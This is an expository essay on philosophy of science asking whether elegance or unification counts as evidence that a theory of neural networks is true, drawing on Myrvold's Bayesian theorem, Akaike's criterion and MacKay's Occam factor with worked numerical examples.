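# Whether elegance or unification is evidence that a theory of neural networks is true

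## What counts as an elegant or unifying theory of neural networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure sets from examples. Networks can recognise images, translate and write text, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues concede in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that engineers still train them largely by trial and error. Several candidate theories try to account for many properties of networks with a few ideas. Some treat learning as compression of the data. Others study infinitely wide networks, where the mathematics becomes manageable. Still others hold that networks represent many concepts in few dimensions, or that large models converge on a shared way of representing the world.

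Researchers often like elegant or unifying theories because they are simple and cover a great deal. Philosophers of science have long debated, without settling, whether that is also a reason to think such theories true. They usually discuss the question under the name of Occam's razor, the principle that one should not posit more than one needs. Sober (2026) writes in *Ockham's Razor* that some philosophers think the principle is bunk, some think it is indispensable, and others defend it only for particular uses.

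### Inside a network

A neural network can learn to classify images such as those in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph reaches the network as 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). The network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this through a series of layers until the last one yields a score for each class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes each setting of the weights as determining a classifier, a function from pictures to labels, and learning as finding a good setting.

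The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Training starts from random weights. At each step the procedure works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, and makes it:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Gradient descent means repeating this step. The aim is a low error on pictures not used in training, and lowering the loss on the training examples is only a way to get there. The generalisation gap is the difference between the error on new pictures and the error on the training examples.

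While a network processes an input, each layer holds a list of numbers, called its activity. The pattern of activity that encodes an input is the network's representation of it, and one can picture this as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in this way, such as a text being in French. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space, where a point further along the direction means the property is more strongly present.

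A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In superposition, a network stores more features than this by using directions that are not all perpendicular. For example, three features in a plane can have directions 120 degrees apart. A fully active feature then adds minus one half to the reading for each of the other two, which does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together.

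A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe is responsible for one behaviour, such as copying a name from the start of a sentence to its end. They test this by switching off or altering components and observing the effect on the behaviour. The search for causal explanations of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability.

### What a theory of networks can be about

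The architecture, data, loss and learning rule used to train a neural network are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues argue that training is hard to understand because it is complex. A complete record of the arithmetic would be accurate but of little use, so a theory has to leave things out. What it can leave out depends on what it is meant to explain.

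Some theories are about how training proceeds, such as how fast the loss falls or how the result depends on the learning rate. Others are about what trained networks have in common, for example that they all use superposition. A claim about a circuit may concern only one particular network. Training is driven by a short update rule, which is some reason to expect a short theory of training. That reason does not extend to a theory of what one network with billions of weights learned to compute, because that also depends on everything in its training data.

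Simon and colleagues compare the study of training to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Physicists and biologists have trusted elegance to different degrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* contrasts the physicist Steven Weinberg with the biologist Francis Crick. Weinberg wrote that he and his colleagues "demand simplicity and rigidity in our principles", while Crick thought Occam's razor was useful in physics but dangerous in biology. If the analogy holds, an elegant account of a single network deserves more suspicion than an elegant account of training.

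*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also recounts a dispute among philosophers over whether trained networks can have unifying explanations. Prasetya started from Philip Kitcher's view that explaining means deriving many facts from a few reusable patterns of argument. He argued that networks resist explanation on this view because each trained network needs its own enormous derivation. Erasmus and Brunet replied that an explanation need not be maximally unifying, so a derivation that unifies less than Newtonian mechanics does can still explain. Prasetya's argument depends on the millions of individually tuned weights in a finished network, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't count against theories of the training process.

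### Senses of elegance

Calling a theory elegant can mean that it posits few entities, that its statement is short, that it has few free parameters (numbers set by fitting the data rather than by the theory), or that its form is pleasing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* reserves "elegance" for the number and conciseness of a theory's principles and uses "parsimony" for the number of kinds of thing it posits. There is often a trade-off between the two. For example, by positing Neptune before anyone had observed it, astronomers added an entity but kept the laws of celestial mechanics as simple as before.

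Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, gives a sharper example. Suppose fifty measurements between 0 and 1, each recorded to 8 bits, happen to lie on a straight line. One theory is the line, which has two free parameters, slope and height. Another theory has only one, α. To construct α, we write each measurement as eight binary digits and string all fifty together after a binary point, which gives a number 400 digits long. To recover the measurement in position k, counting from zero, we multiply α by 2^(8k) and drop everything before the point. The first eight digits after the point are then that measurement.

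The rival has one free parameter and the line has two, so the rival is simpler by that count. But it is much more complex by description length, the number of bits needed to state a theory in an agreed language. Both formulas are short, but the rival's parameter takes 400 bits, while two 16-bit numbers, or 32 bits, specify the line precisely enough. The rival would also have fitted any other fifty numbers equally well, because it stores the data without compressing them. It can't usefully predict a fifty-first measurement, because its digits have run out and the recipe returns zero whatever the first fifty were. Boué also builds a smooth, elegant-looking version from a sine function, and takes the exercise as a reason to doubt that counting parameters measures complexity.

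In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) list three measures of simplicity for accounts of a network's internals: the number of entities, the description length, and the length of the shortest program that generates the account. They note that these measures may rank the same accounts differently. Calling one account simpler than another is therefore not a definite claim unless the researcher specifies the measure.

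Symmetry is the part of beauty that is easiest to analyze. A picture of a cat still shows a cat when the cat moves to the left. A convolutional network builds in this symmetry, so it needs fewer parameters than a fully connected network. Bloem-Reddy (2021), in *Beauty in Machine Learning*, says this benefit depends on the process behind the data having the symmetry. When it does, the symmetric model is simpler and fits at least as well. The elegant design helps because the data have the symmetry, and that needs its own evidence.

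"Simple" can describe a network as well as a theory about networks. In classical statistical learning theory, a class of functions is simple if it has low capacity, meaning that it cannot fit just any set of labels. A theorem shows that when a learning procedure chooses from such a class and has enough data, its error on the training examples is probably close to its error on new ones. Modern networks are drawn from a class so large that this guarantee is uninformative, yet many of them fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. According to newer explanations, training tends to select simple functions from among those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this is simplicity of an individual function, that no theorem connects it to success on new data, and that calling it simplicity obscures a substantive assumption. One can accept their objection and still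 hold, on separate grounds, that a theory of networks is better for being simple.

### Evidence and unification

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change the probabilities of theories. For two rival theories, T₁ and T₂, and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

P(T₁ given E) / P(T₂ given E) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(E given T₁) / P(E given T₂)]

The first factor on the right is the ratio of the theories' probabilities before the evidence. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if one theory is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Suppose T₁ and T₂ start out equally probable, and an experiment gives a result that had a probability of 0.6 under T₁ and 0.15 under T₂. The likelihood ratio is 4, so if these are the only candidates, T₁ now has a probability of 0.8. If the result had been equally probable under both theories, the ratio would have been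 1 and the theories' probabilities would not have changed.

Elegance can affect belief in a theory in two ways. It may raise the theory's probability before the evidence comes in, as the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed in 1921 when they assigned higher prior probabilities to simpler equations. Karl Popper disputed their proposal, arguing that simpler theories are often less probable. Alternatively, an elegant theory may make the evidence more probable than its rivals do. Anyone who offers elegance as evidence should say which of these they mean.

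A theory unifies facts that had seemed unrelated when it covers them with the same few assumptions. Myrvold (2017), in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, distinguishes two kinds of unification. A theory achieves mutual-information unification if, supposing the theory is true, learning one fact tells you more about another than it otherwise would. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces, on average, your uncertainty about another. It is zero for two independent coin tosses and high for the heights of a tree measured on successive days. In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, Myrvold described this kind of unification as making phenomena "informationally relevant to each other". A theory achieves common-origin unification if it traces several facts to one source, whether or not learning one of them then tells you more about the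 others.

A theory can connect facts so that measuring some helps predict others, or it can merely trace them to a common source. For example, suppose a theory implies that a network's error falls as a power of its number of weights N, so that error = c × N^(−a), but leaves c and a open. Under this theory, measuring the error at two sizes determines both constants, and therefore the error at every other size. Now suppose another theory attributes two facts to gradient descent, how quickly networks learn and how easily tiny changes to a picture mislead them, but leaves the size of each effect open and unconnected. Measuring the speed of learning would then give no information about how easily the network is misled.

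Unification is not just a form of elegance either. Sober illustrates this with experiments in which chimpanzees reach for food in ways that a watching experimenter cannot see. The hypothesis that chimpanzees represent what others see accounts for many of these experiments, whereas its opponents need a different behavioural rule for each. But the opponents posit one fewer mental capacity, so both sides can and do claim parsimony.

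### Believing a theory, pursuing it and using it

Suppose a laboratory considers two untested theories equally probable, but one yields a prediction after an afternoon's algebra and the other after a year of computation. The laboratory has a good reason to start with the easier theory, but no reason to believe it more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes an epistemic form of Occam's razor (believe the simpler theory, other things equal) from a methodological form (adopt it as a working theory), and notes that the two need different justifications. A theory can also be useful when its assumptions are false, since no real network is infinitely wide, but a theory of infinitely wide networks may still give good approximations.

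Bloem-Reddy brings this distinction to machine learning in a workshop draft. In a "logic of justification," beauty is a reason to believe a theory without empirical evidence, while in a "logic of pursuit," it is a reason to develop a theory that nobody has yet tested enough. He accepts beauty as a reason to pursue a theory but is wary of it as a reason to believe one. He cites the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who mostly blames the stalling of fundamental physics on her colleagues' attachment to beautiful theories, especially string theory. He worries most when large groups of researchers keep working on a theory mainly because it is beautiful.

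He also draws on a psychological theory of the sense of beauty. According to Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, people respond more favourably to an object the more easily they can process it, and simplicity and symmetry both make processing easier. If that is right, researchers would find short, symmetric theories beautiful whether or not those theories were true. Sober likewise says we cannot conclude that simplicity bears on truth just because people find simple theories easy to understand and beautiful.

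Bloem-Reddy finds a link between simplicity and success for trained systems in the classical bounds on generalisation, where the error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a term for complexity. The link holds only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Otherwise, the error can be arbitrarily large. A theorist applying this argument to theories about networks would need some assurance that future phenomena will resemble those that prompted the theory, which is hard to get in a field whose systems change every few months.

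Differences in taste are also useful when a field is choosing which theories to pursue. Bloem-Reddy takes from Thomas Kuhn the idea that researchers who weigh shared values differently spread a field's risk. It is sensible for some people to work on the beautiful theory and others on the ugly one, but who works on a theory doesn't affect how likely it is to be true.

Simon and colleagues treat simplicity as a goal. They want a theory of training that is "simple, illuminating, and satisfying", list this among seven requirements that also include being predictive, and rely on experiment to verify each major development. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and count simplicity and unification among the "reliable indicators of truth" for explanations of a network's internals, other things being equal, though they consider the right measure of simplicity an open question. Their claim is easier to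 assess for unification than for simplicity. They measure unification by how much more probable an explanation makes a set of observations together than it makes them one at a time, which connects it to the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. A count of entities has no such connection, so the claim that fewer entities indicate truth needs a separate argument.

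## When unification makes a theory more probable

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century English philosopher and historian of science, thought that unification was a test of truth. Scientists sometimes devise a hypothesis to fit one class of facts and then find that it also fits a quite different class that they did not have in mind. Whewell called this a consilience of inductions, and wrote that "no accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence." *Unification and Surprise* (Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, 2025) recounts his best-known example, Newton's law of gravitation. The law explained Kepler's third law, which relates the planets' periods to their distances from the sun. It also explained Kepler's first two laws, although nobody had seen a connection between the three.

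He gave no way to calculate how much such a coincidence should raise confidence in a hypothesis. Myrvold gave one in 2003, using only the rules of probability.

### Facts that inform each other

Myrvold measures the support that a fact e gives to a hypothesis h as log₂[P(h | e) / P(h)]. A fact that doubles the probability of h gives it one bit of support, and a fact that leaves the probability unchanged gives it none. By Bayes' rule, this measure also equals log₂[P(e | h) / P(e)].

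How probable h makes the two facts together depends on how probable it makes each of them, and on one further factor:

P(e₁ and e₂ given h) = P(e₁ given h) × P(e₂ given h) × k(h)

Here k(h) is the factor by which learning e₁ would raise the probability of e₂ if h were true. It is 1 if the facts are independent under h, and greater than 1 if e₁ is then a reason to expect e₂. An equation of the same form holds without assuming h, with its own factor k. Dividing the equation that assumes h by the one that doesn't, and taking logarithms, gives the theorem:

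support from both facts = support from e₁ + support from e₂ + (log₂ k(h) − log₂ k)

The term in brackets, called mutual-information unification, measures how much more informative each fact is about the other if h is true than otherwise. The theorem holds for any prior probabilities, so we can prefer a theory that unifies in this sense without assuming that nature is simple.

Suppose a researcher measures two quantities, A and B, each equally likely to fall into any of ten bins. Under a unifying theory, A's bin determines B's bin, but under a rival theory, A and B are independent. The researcher finds A in bin 3 and B in bin 7, the bin that the unifying theory pairs with bin 3. This pair of results had a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 under the unifying theory and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the rival. The likelihood ratio is 10, so if each theory had a probability of 0.5 before the measurements,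 the unifying theory now has a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91.

Neither measurement favours the unifying theory by itself, because each result has a probability of 0.1 under both theories. All the support comes from the link the theory predicts between the two quantities. If the rival had been true, B would have landed in a different bin nine times out of ten, which would have refuted the unifying theory. If the unifying theory also fixed the bin of a third quantity, and that quantity landed in that bin, the likelihood ratio would be 100 and the theory's probability would be about 0.99.

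*On the Evidential Import of Unification* describes how the physicist Jean Perrin argued that atoms exist. He assembled thirteen distinct phenomena, each of which yields a value for Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance) if atoms exist. The values agreed, and there would have been no reason to expect them to if matter were continuous.

If the link is looser, the unifying theory puts B in the matching bin only with some probability, and B is otherwise equally likely to land in any of the other nine.

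| Probability of a match under the unifying theory | Probability of the observed pair | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the theory, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the bottom row, the theory may still trace A and B to a single named source, but the match is no evidence that the theory is true. The theory that merely traces two facts about networks to gradient descent belongs in this row.

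### Two examples from astronomy

Copernicus's sun-centred system is a standard example of a theory that people preferred for its simplicity. But Thomas Kuhn pointed out that it was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred system and hardly simpler in its number of circles, since both used more than thirty. He concluded that astronomers at first had only taste to go by. Myrvold thinks this conclusion is premature because Kuhn left out how each system relates one observation to another.

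Mars takes 1.88 years to circle the sky relative to the stars. About every 2.14 years, it appears to stop and move backwards for a while. In a sun-centred system, this happens when the earth overtakes Mars. The earth completes one lap a year and Mars completes 1/1.88 of a lap, so the earth gains about 0.468 of a lap each year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.468, or 2.14, years. In this system, we can therefore calculate how often Mars reverses from how long it takes to go around.

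In a basic earth-centred system, Mars moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels around the earth on a larger circle. An astronomer can set the speed on the epicycle freely, so Mars could reverse direction any number of times on each trip around the larger circle, and the length of the trip gives no information about the reversals. The other planets follow the same pattern, which further strengthens the case for the sun-centred system.

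Ptolemy had noticed that motion on the epicycles is synchronised with the sun, and he built this into his model as a rule instead of leaving the speeds free. With that rule, the earth-centred system also yields the figure of 2.14 years and gets the same support from the observation. But nothing else in the earth-centred system gives a reason to expect the rule, so Myrvold argues that the system with the rule should start out much less probable than the system without it. Ptolemy could still keep his own system. He thought that a moving earth would leave the clouds behind, and someone who believes that can reasonably give the sun-centred system a very low prior.

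Newton's argument for the inverse-square law works in the same way. Suppose that a single force directed at the sun governs all the planets, and that it varies as some power λ of the distance. Newton showed that if a planet's farthest point from the sun advances by p degrees in each revolution, then λ = (360/(360 + p))² − 3 for a nearly circular orbit. The farthest points barely move, so p is about 0 and λ is about −2. With this exponent, the planets' periods must increase as the 3/2 power of their distances, which is Kepler's third law. If each planet obeyed its own law of force, we could not infer from the steadiness of one orbit how the periods of different planets compare.

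In all these cases, the theory must still have some numbers left to fill in. Once an astronomer has filled in every number in Ptolemy's system or Copernicus's, the system implies both facts about Mars with certainty, so learning one can't make the other more probable. Whether a theory unifies some facts therefore depends on what it implied before anyone fitted it to them. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober instead attribute the advantage of unified theories to their having fewer free parameters with which to fit noise. Myrvold notes that this kind of advantage shrinks as the data become more precise, whereas the support in his theorem does not.

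### Whether a common origin counts

Copernicus's theory links the planets' apparent motions and also traces them to one source, the earth's motion. *On the Evidential Import of Unification* concludes that only the link adds to the evidence's support for the theory.

The paper's main example is a pair of identical reports, each listing the results of ten coin tosses. If both reports record the same ten tosses of a fair coin, they were certain to match. If they record tosses of two different fair coins, the chance of a match was 1 in 1,024. The match therefore favours the one-coin hypothesis over the two-coin hypothesis by a factor of 1,024. The hypothesis that there were two coins and they happened to land the same way every time gains the same factor, because it also makes a match certain, although it involves no common origin. It is still a poor hypothesis, because it started out 1,024 times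 less probable than the plain two-coin hypothesis, and the gain only makes the two equally probable.

A theory can also give two facts a common origin without making either fact more probable given the other. Blanchard (2018), in *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification*, adapts an example from Marc Lange about a patient, Jones, who has pleuritis (an inflammation around the lungs) and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus would explain both symptoms. So would flu, which can cause the pleuritis, together with a rare disorder called Bloom's syndrome, which can cause the rash. Each symptom is evidence for the other only because both are signs of lupus, so once we assume that Jones has lupus, the rash doesn't make the pleuritis any more probable. The symptoms are also independent under the two-disease hypothesis. If each symptom is also as probable under one diagnosis as under the other, the likelihood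 ratio is 1, and the symptoms do not favour lupus even though lupus unifies them.

Lange objected in 2004 that mutual information is a poor guide to support, in part because it makes support too easy to get. As Castellani and colleagues summarise the objection, someone could combine two unrelated theories and gain support on Myrvold's account, even though nobody would say that the result unifies anything. The combined theory must include some connection to gain this support. Myrvold points out that merely asserting two independent facts together does not unify them, because given that assertion, both are certain and neither can make the other more probable.

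A connection is easy to add, though. In the ten-bin example, someone could add to the rival theory the claim that B will just happen to land in the bin that the unifying theory pairs with A's. The patched theory then gives the observed pair a probability of 0.1, the same as the unifying theory does. In his own example, Lange compared Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in quanta with the hypothesis that light merely behaves, by coincidence, as if it did. Both link the same phenomena, but Lange thought the phenomena supported Einstein's hypothesis more because only Einstein's explained them.

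Jonah Schupbach and Myrvold both accept that theories like the patched one gain support. According to Castellani and colleagues, they reply that this seems wrong only to someone who already assumes that unification must explain something to confirm a theory. Myrvold also distinguishes how much the evidence raises a theory's probability from how high that probability ends up. Suppose the unifying theory and its rival each start at 0.5, and the patched theory, a special case of the rival, starts at 0.05. After the match, the patched theory rises to 0.09 and the unifying theory to 0.91.

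This is enough to reject the stapled theory as long as people give the added connection a suitably low prior. In the ten-bin example, they can find that prior by counting bins. With real theories, someone has to judge how improbable the connection was, and the person who added it may not be the best one to do so.

Blanchard looks for the advantage of a common origin in the prior instead. Suppose that lupus, flu and Bloom's syndrome each have a probability of 0.01 before the doctor hears of any symptoms, and that flu and Bloom's syndrome are independent. The lupus hypothesis then has a prior of 0.01, and the two-disease hypothesis 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Since both hypotheses predict the symptoms equally well, lupus is still a hundred times more probable after the doctor hears of them. Blanchard shows that the logarithm of a hypothesis's prior is the sum of the log priors of its explanations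 for each fact, plus a term he calls explanatory coherence, which measures how far those explanations make each other more probable. Lupus has high coherence because it explains the rash and the pleuritis in the same way. The advantage comes from multiplying probabilities, so no special rule in favour of unity is needed.

This connects a count of entities or causes to truth, but only conditionally. Myrvold discusses a diagnosis of the same form and points out that the doctor should consider how common the diseases are. If more patients have the two separate diseases together than have the single disease that explains all the symptoms, the doctor should favour the two diseases. A theory with one assumption has the higher prior only if that assumption is more probable than the conjunction of its rival's assumptions.

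Blanchard's account does not support Lange's claim either. A hypothesis that traces several facts to one brute coincidence usually has a low prior, but it scores at least as well on his measure as one that traces them to a law. Blanchard acknowledges that his account does not favor common origins as such, and he thinks this is worth accepting to reconcile explanatory unification with Bayes' rule.

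### When a unified theory comes as a surprise

Castellani and colleagues think Myrvold left out a kind of evidence. His theorem is about the facts that a theory covers, but they also count it as evidence that scientists managed to find a unified theory at all.

Their argument applies when scientists have data from two or more distinct domains, do not expect any unified theory to cover these domains because the data are so different and the phenomena so complex, and find one anyway. They argue that the best explanation for why the data permit a unified theory is that the viable theory is itself unified. By a viable theory they mean one that agrees with all the data that anyone could collect in its domain, and they use this in place of the harder notion of a true theory. How much this supports the particular theory that scientists have found depends on how many unified alternatives there are.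 If the discovery opened the way to many more unified theories, each would receive only a small share of the support.

Write U for the claim that the viable theory is unified, and F for the discovery of a unified theory that fits the data so far. Let s be the probability that some unified theory would fit those data even if the viable theory were not unified. Their formula for the effect of the discovery is then:

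P(U given F) = P(U) / [P(U) + P(not U) × s]

In their toy example, one possible theory is unified and nine are not. The unified theory starts out twice as probable as each of the others, so its prior is 2/11, or 0.18. If s is 1, scientists were bound to find a unified theory, and its probability stays at 0.18. If s is 0.1, the probability that the viable theory is unified rises to 0.69. They then allow for some chance that a second unified theory exists, which lowers the probability of the one scientists actually found to 0.66.

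The likelihood ratio is 10, as in the ten-bin example, so Bayes' rule turns odds of 2 to 9 into 20 to 9, which raises the probability to 0.69. The disagreement with Myrvold is therefore about what may count as evidence, not about how to handle it. The difficulty is estimating s.

Physicists can occasionally calculate the probability that the facts would fit a unifying theory by chance. Grand unified theories treat the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as aspects of a single force, which is possible only if the known particles fall into certain patterns. Castellani and colleagues cite an estimate that a set of particles would do so by chance about 3.2 per cent of the time. If grand unification had a prior probability of 0.03, discovering that the particles fit would raise its probability to 0.49. Experiments have since failed to find the proton decay that the simplest of these theories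 predicts. That counts against the simplest theory more than against grand unification in general, but it shows that even a surprising fit is far from equivalent to an experimental test.

In other cases, Castellani and colleagues find that surprise at how much a theory unifies does not confirm it. One is the spread of the Indo-European languages. A popular theory tied it to the expansion of farming from Anatolia, beginning around the sixth millennium BC, and another to horse riders who came out of the Eurasian steppe around 3000 BC. Both theories explained the language family's success by a single major cultural change. But the data only weakly constrained such accounts, so a diligent scholar could expect to construct a unified one whether or not the real history was unified. Genetic studies of humans and horses have since made both theories more doubtful. Castellani and colleagues make a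 similar point about conspiracy theories. Believers are surprised at how much a single plot explains, but a theorist free to invent plots can explain almost anything with one.

It is easier to decide that a unified theory was unsurprising after it has run into trouble, so the argument would be more useful if researchers estimated s in advance. For example, someone who uses compression to explain a range of facts about neural networks could first check whether compression would have explained the opposite facts just as well. If so, s is close to 1, and the theory's scope is no evidence for it.

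### Philosophers who deny a general link

Some philosophers think that arguments of this kind show less than their proponents claim, because simplicity and related virtues have no general connection to truth. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), calls these virtues pragmatic because he thinks they give scientists reasons to use a theory and work on it, but no reason to believe it. He holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, that is, right about everything people can observe.

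In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen also argues against giving theories extra credit for explaining well. Suppose you update your beliefs by Bayes' rule and then add a bonus for the theory that best explains the evidence. A bookmaker who knows your policy can offer you a series of bets that together guarantee you a loss, even though you will find each one acceptable when it is offered.

Myrvold can accept this argument, because his theorem gives unification no bonus beyond the support already in the likelihoods. In a footnote, he imagines a preacher of unification who urges people to raise their confidence in unifying theories. Asked whether they should raise it more than they otherwise would, the preacher says, "Exactly as much as you would anyway." Peter Lipton defended a more modest role for explanation. He argued that people are often bad at judging likelihoods, and that asking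 which theory would best explain the evidence may be a workable substitute. Myrvold allows this as a rule of thumb, but would follow the calculation when the two disagree.

Van Fraassen could answer that the theorem supports only empirical adequacy. Einstein's light quanta and the coincidence that mimics them have the same observable consequences, so no observation can favour one over the other, and only their priors differ. This problem is less severe for theories of how networks train, since experimenters can record training completely. It returns when a theory goes beyond the record, for example by claiming that a network uses a certain direction in its activity space to represent a concept.

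Nancy Cartwright doubts that the world itself is unified. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that scientific laws hold mainly in special arrangements, such as a shielded apparatus in a laboratory, and that together they form a patchwork. She borrows Otto Neurath's example of a banknote that the wind blows around a city square. Physicists have no model for calculating where it will land, and Cartwright sees no good evidence that the laws of mechanics alone would determine it.

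If Cartwright is right, unifying theories should have low priors, but they can still gain support when the link they propose shows up in the data. Suppose the unifying theory in the ten-bin example starts at 0.05 instead of 0.5. One match raises it to 0.34, and matches on two further quantities raise it to 0.98. The argument from surprise is also stronger in a patchwork world, provided that data from unrelated patches would seldom fit a unified theory by chance. But these replies apply only to the conditions under which someone has tested the link. Cartwright's main objection is to extending laws beyond such conditions, and it applies equally to a law that researchers have established on small networks and then assume for large ones.

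John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), rejects universal rules for weighing evidence, including a rule that favours simplicity. He argues that when scientists appeal to simplicity with good reason, they are relying on particular facts about their subject. For example, people who predict tides fit sums of sine waves to the records rather than polynomials because the moon and the sun drive the tides in regular cycles, not because the formula looks simpler. Convolutional networks fit his view well, since their advantage depends on a symmetry in the data.

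A defender of simplicity can object that scientists presumably inferred these background facts from other evidence, and may have relied on simplicity to do so. Norton replies that those inferences rest on further facts, and that no general rule is needed at any point. Whoever is right about simplicity, unification has a better claim to generality, because Myrvold's theorem is the same in every subject, although the probabilities that go into it vary. The likelihood ratio of 10 in the ten-bin example depends on the bins being equally likely. If A fell into bin 3 nine times out of ten anyway, and B fell into bin 7 just as often, the observed pair would have a probability of 0.9 under the unifying theory and 0.81 under the rival, a ratio of only 1.1. A researcher would have to know something about A and B to tell which case applied.

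## How to test a unifying theory by its predictions

Myrvold's theorem compares how probable the facts are under rival theories, but researchers often start with only one theory, which fits their measurements well. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) gives the example of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" produces it and continues with 15 and 19. A rule that follows each number x with −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11 also produces it, but continues with −19.9 and 1,043.8. Both rules fit the first four numbers perfectly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either.

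Real measurements also contain noise. If ten noisy measurements lie near a straight line, a polynomial with ten free parameters can pass through all of them, but only by fitting the noise. It may then be far off between the points. Statisticians call this overfitting. Extra parameters never make the best fit worse, so a researcher who always picks the best-fitting theory will tend to pick the most flexible one.

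### Akaike's criterion

A unifying theory often has fewer free parameters than a set of separate theories for the same facts, and then it usually fits a little worse. In 1994, Forster and Sober used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to work out when it should still predict better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the formula:

estimated predictive accuracy of M = log P(data given L(M)) − k

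M is a model (a formula with free parameters), L(M) is the version of M that best fits the data, k is the number of free parameters, and the logarithm is natural. Norton (2012) writes in *Simplicity in Model Selection* that this was "quite a revelation" to philosophers, who had thought that applying simplicity required the highest level of insight rather than a mechanical rule.

The penalty corrects for fitting the noise in the data. Suppose a researcher estimates a quantity by averaging noisy measurements. The average follows their noise, so it fits them slightly better than the true value does, by an expected ½ in log-likelihood. On an equal number of new measurements, it fits worse than the true value, again by an expected ½. The log-likelihood on the old data therefore overstates the log-likelihood on new data by an expected 1, and each further parameter adds another 1.

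For example, suppose a network's error falls as c × N^(−a) on a text dataset and on a picture dataset, where N is the number of weights. A unifying model has one exponent a for both datasets and a separate c for each, so it has three free parameters. A model with separate exponents has four. The fourth parameter is worth keeping only if it raises the maximum log-likelihood by more than 1.

Say the best-fitting exponents are 0.30 for texts and 0.33 for pictures, each with a standard error of 0.01. If the noise is normally distributed and its size is known, the gain from separate exponents is:

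(0.33 − 0.30)² / [2 × (0.01² + 0.01²)] = 2.25

The gain is more than 1, so Akaike's criterion favours separate exponents. With exponents of 0.30 and 0.31, the gain would have been only 0.25, and the criterion would have favoured the shared exponent.

Neither verdict shows which model is true. If the two datasets shared an exponent, the criterion would still favour separate ones about 16 per cent of the time, however much data the researcher collected. If the true exponents were 0.300 and 0.305, the model with a shared exponent would be false but would predict better on average, because estimating a second exponent would add more error than ignoring the difference. Shmueli warns in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that researchers in many fields wrongly assume that a model that explains well must also predict well.

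Akaike's result assumes that there are enough data for the errors in the estimates to be roughly normally distributed, that the model is close to the truth, and that the number of parameters reflects the model's flexibility. Boué's model violates the last assumption because it stores fifty measurements in a single parameter. It fits them perfectly, but the formula would subtract only 1 for that parameter.

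The result also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old. Two formulas for the loss of a network with N weights, 10 × N^(−0.25) and 0.05 + 12.1 × N^(−0.276), agree to within 2 per cent for networks of between ten thousand and a million weights. At ten billion weights, the first gives a loss of 0.03 and the second 0.07. A researcher who measured only the smaller networks could not use Akaike's criterion to learn which formula to trust for the large one.

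### The Occam factor

Akaike's criterion looks only at the best-fitting version of a model, whereas Bayes' rule takes all the versions into account. The probability of the data under a theory with a free parameter is an average over the values that the parameter could have had. If the theory allowed a wide range of values and most of them fit badly, the average is low. When the data narrow the parameter to a small part of its range, MacKay uses the approximation:

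P(data given theory) ≈ best-fit likelihood × (width after the data / width before the data)

He calls the ratio of widths the Occam factor. If a parameter could have been anywhere in a range of 10 and the data narrow it to a width of 0.1, the Occam factor is 0.01. This factor multiplies the theory's best-fit likelihood, so the parameter is worth having only if it raises that likelihood more than 100-fold. That is an increase of 4.6 in the log-likelihood, whereas Akaike's criterion requires only 1.

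In the number example, suppose the starting number and the number to add can each be any whole number from −50 to 50. The theory "add some whole number" gives the observed sequence a probability of 1/101 × 1/101, or about 0.0001. The cubic theory needs a starting number and three fractions. MacKay lets each fraction have a numerator from −50 to 50 and a denominator from 1 to 50, which gives the sequence a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². If the two theories start with equal priors, the additive theory ends up about forty million times as probable as the cubic one, even though both fit the sequence perfectly.

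The same calculation measures how much coincidences count against a theory. MacKay imagines a picture in which a box seems to continue behind a tree trunk. If there are two boxes, their matching heights and colours are coincidences. On his assumptions, the heights count against two boxes by a factor of 20 and the colours by a factor of 16. Two hidden edges add a factor of 2 each. Altogether, the data favour one box by about 1,000 to 1.

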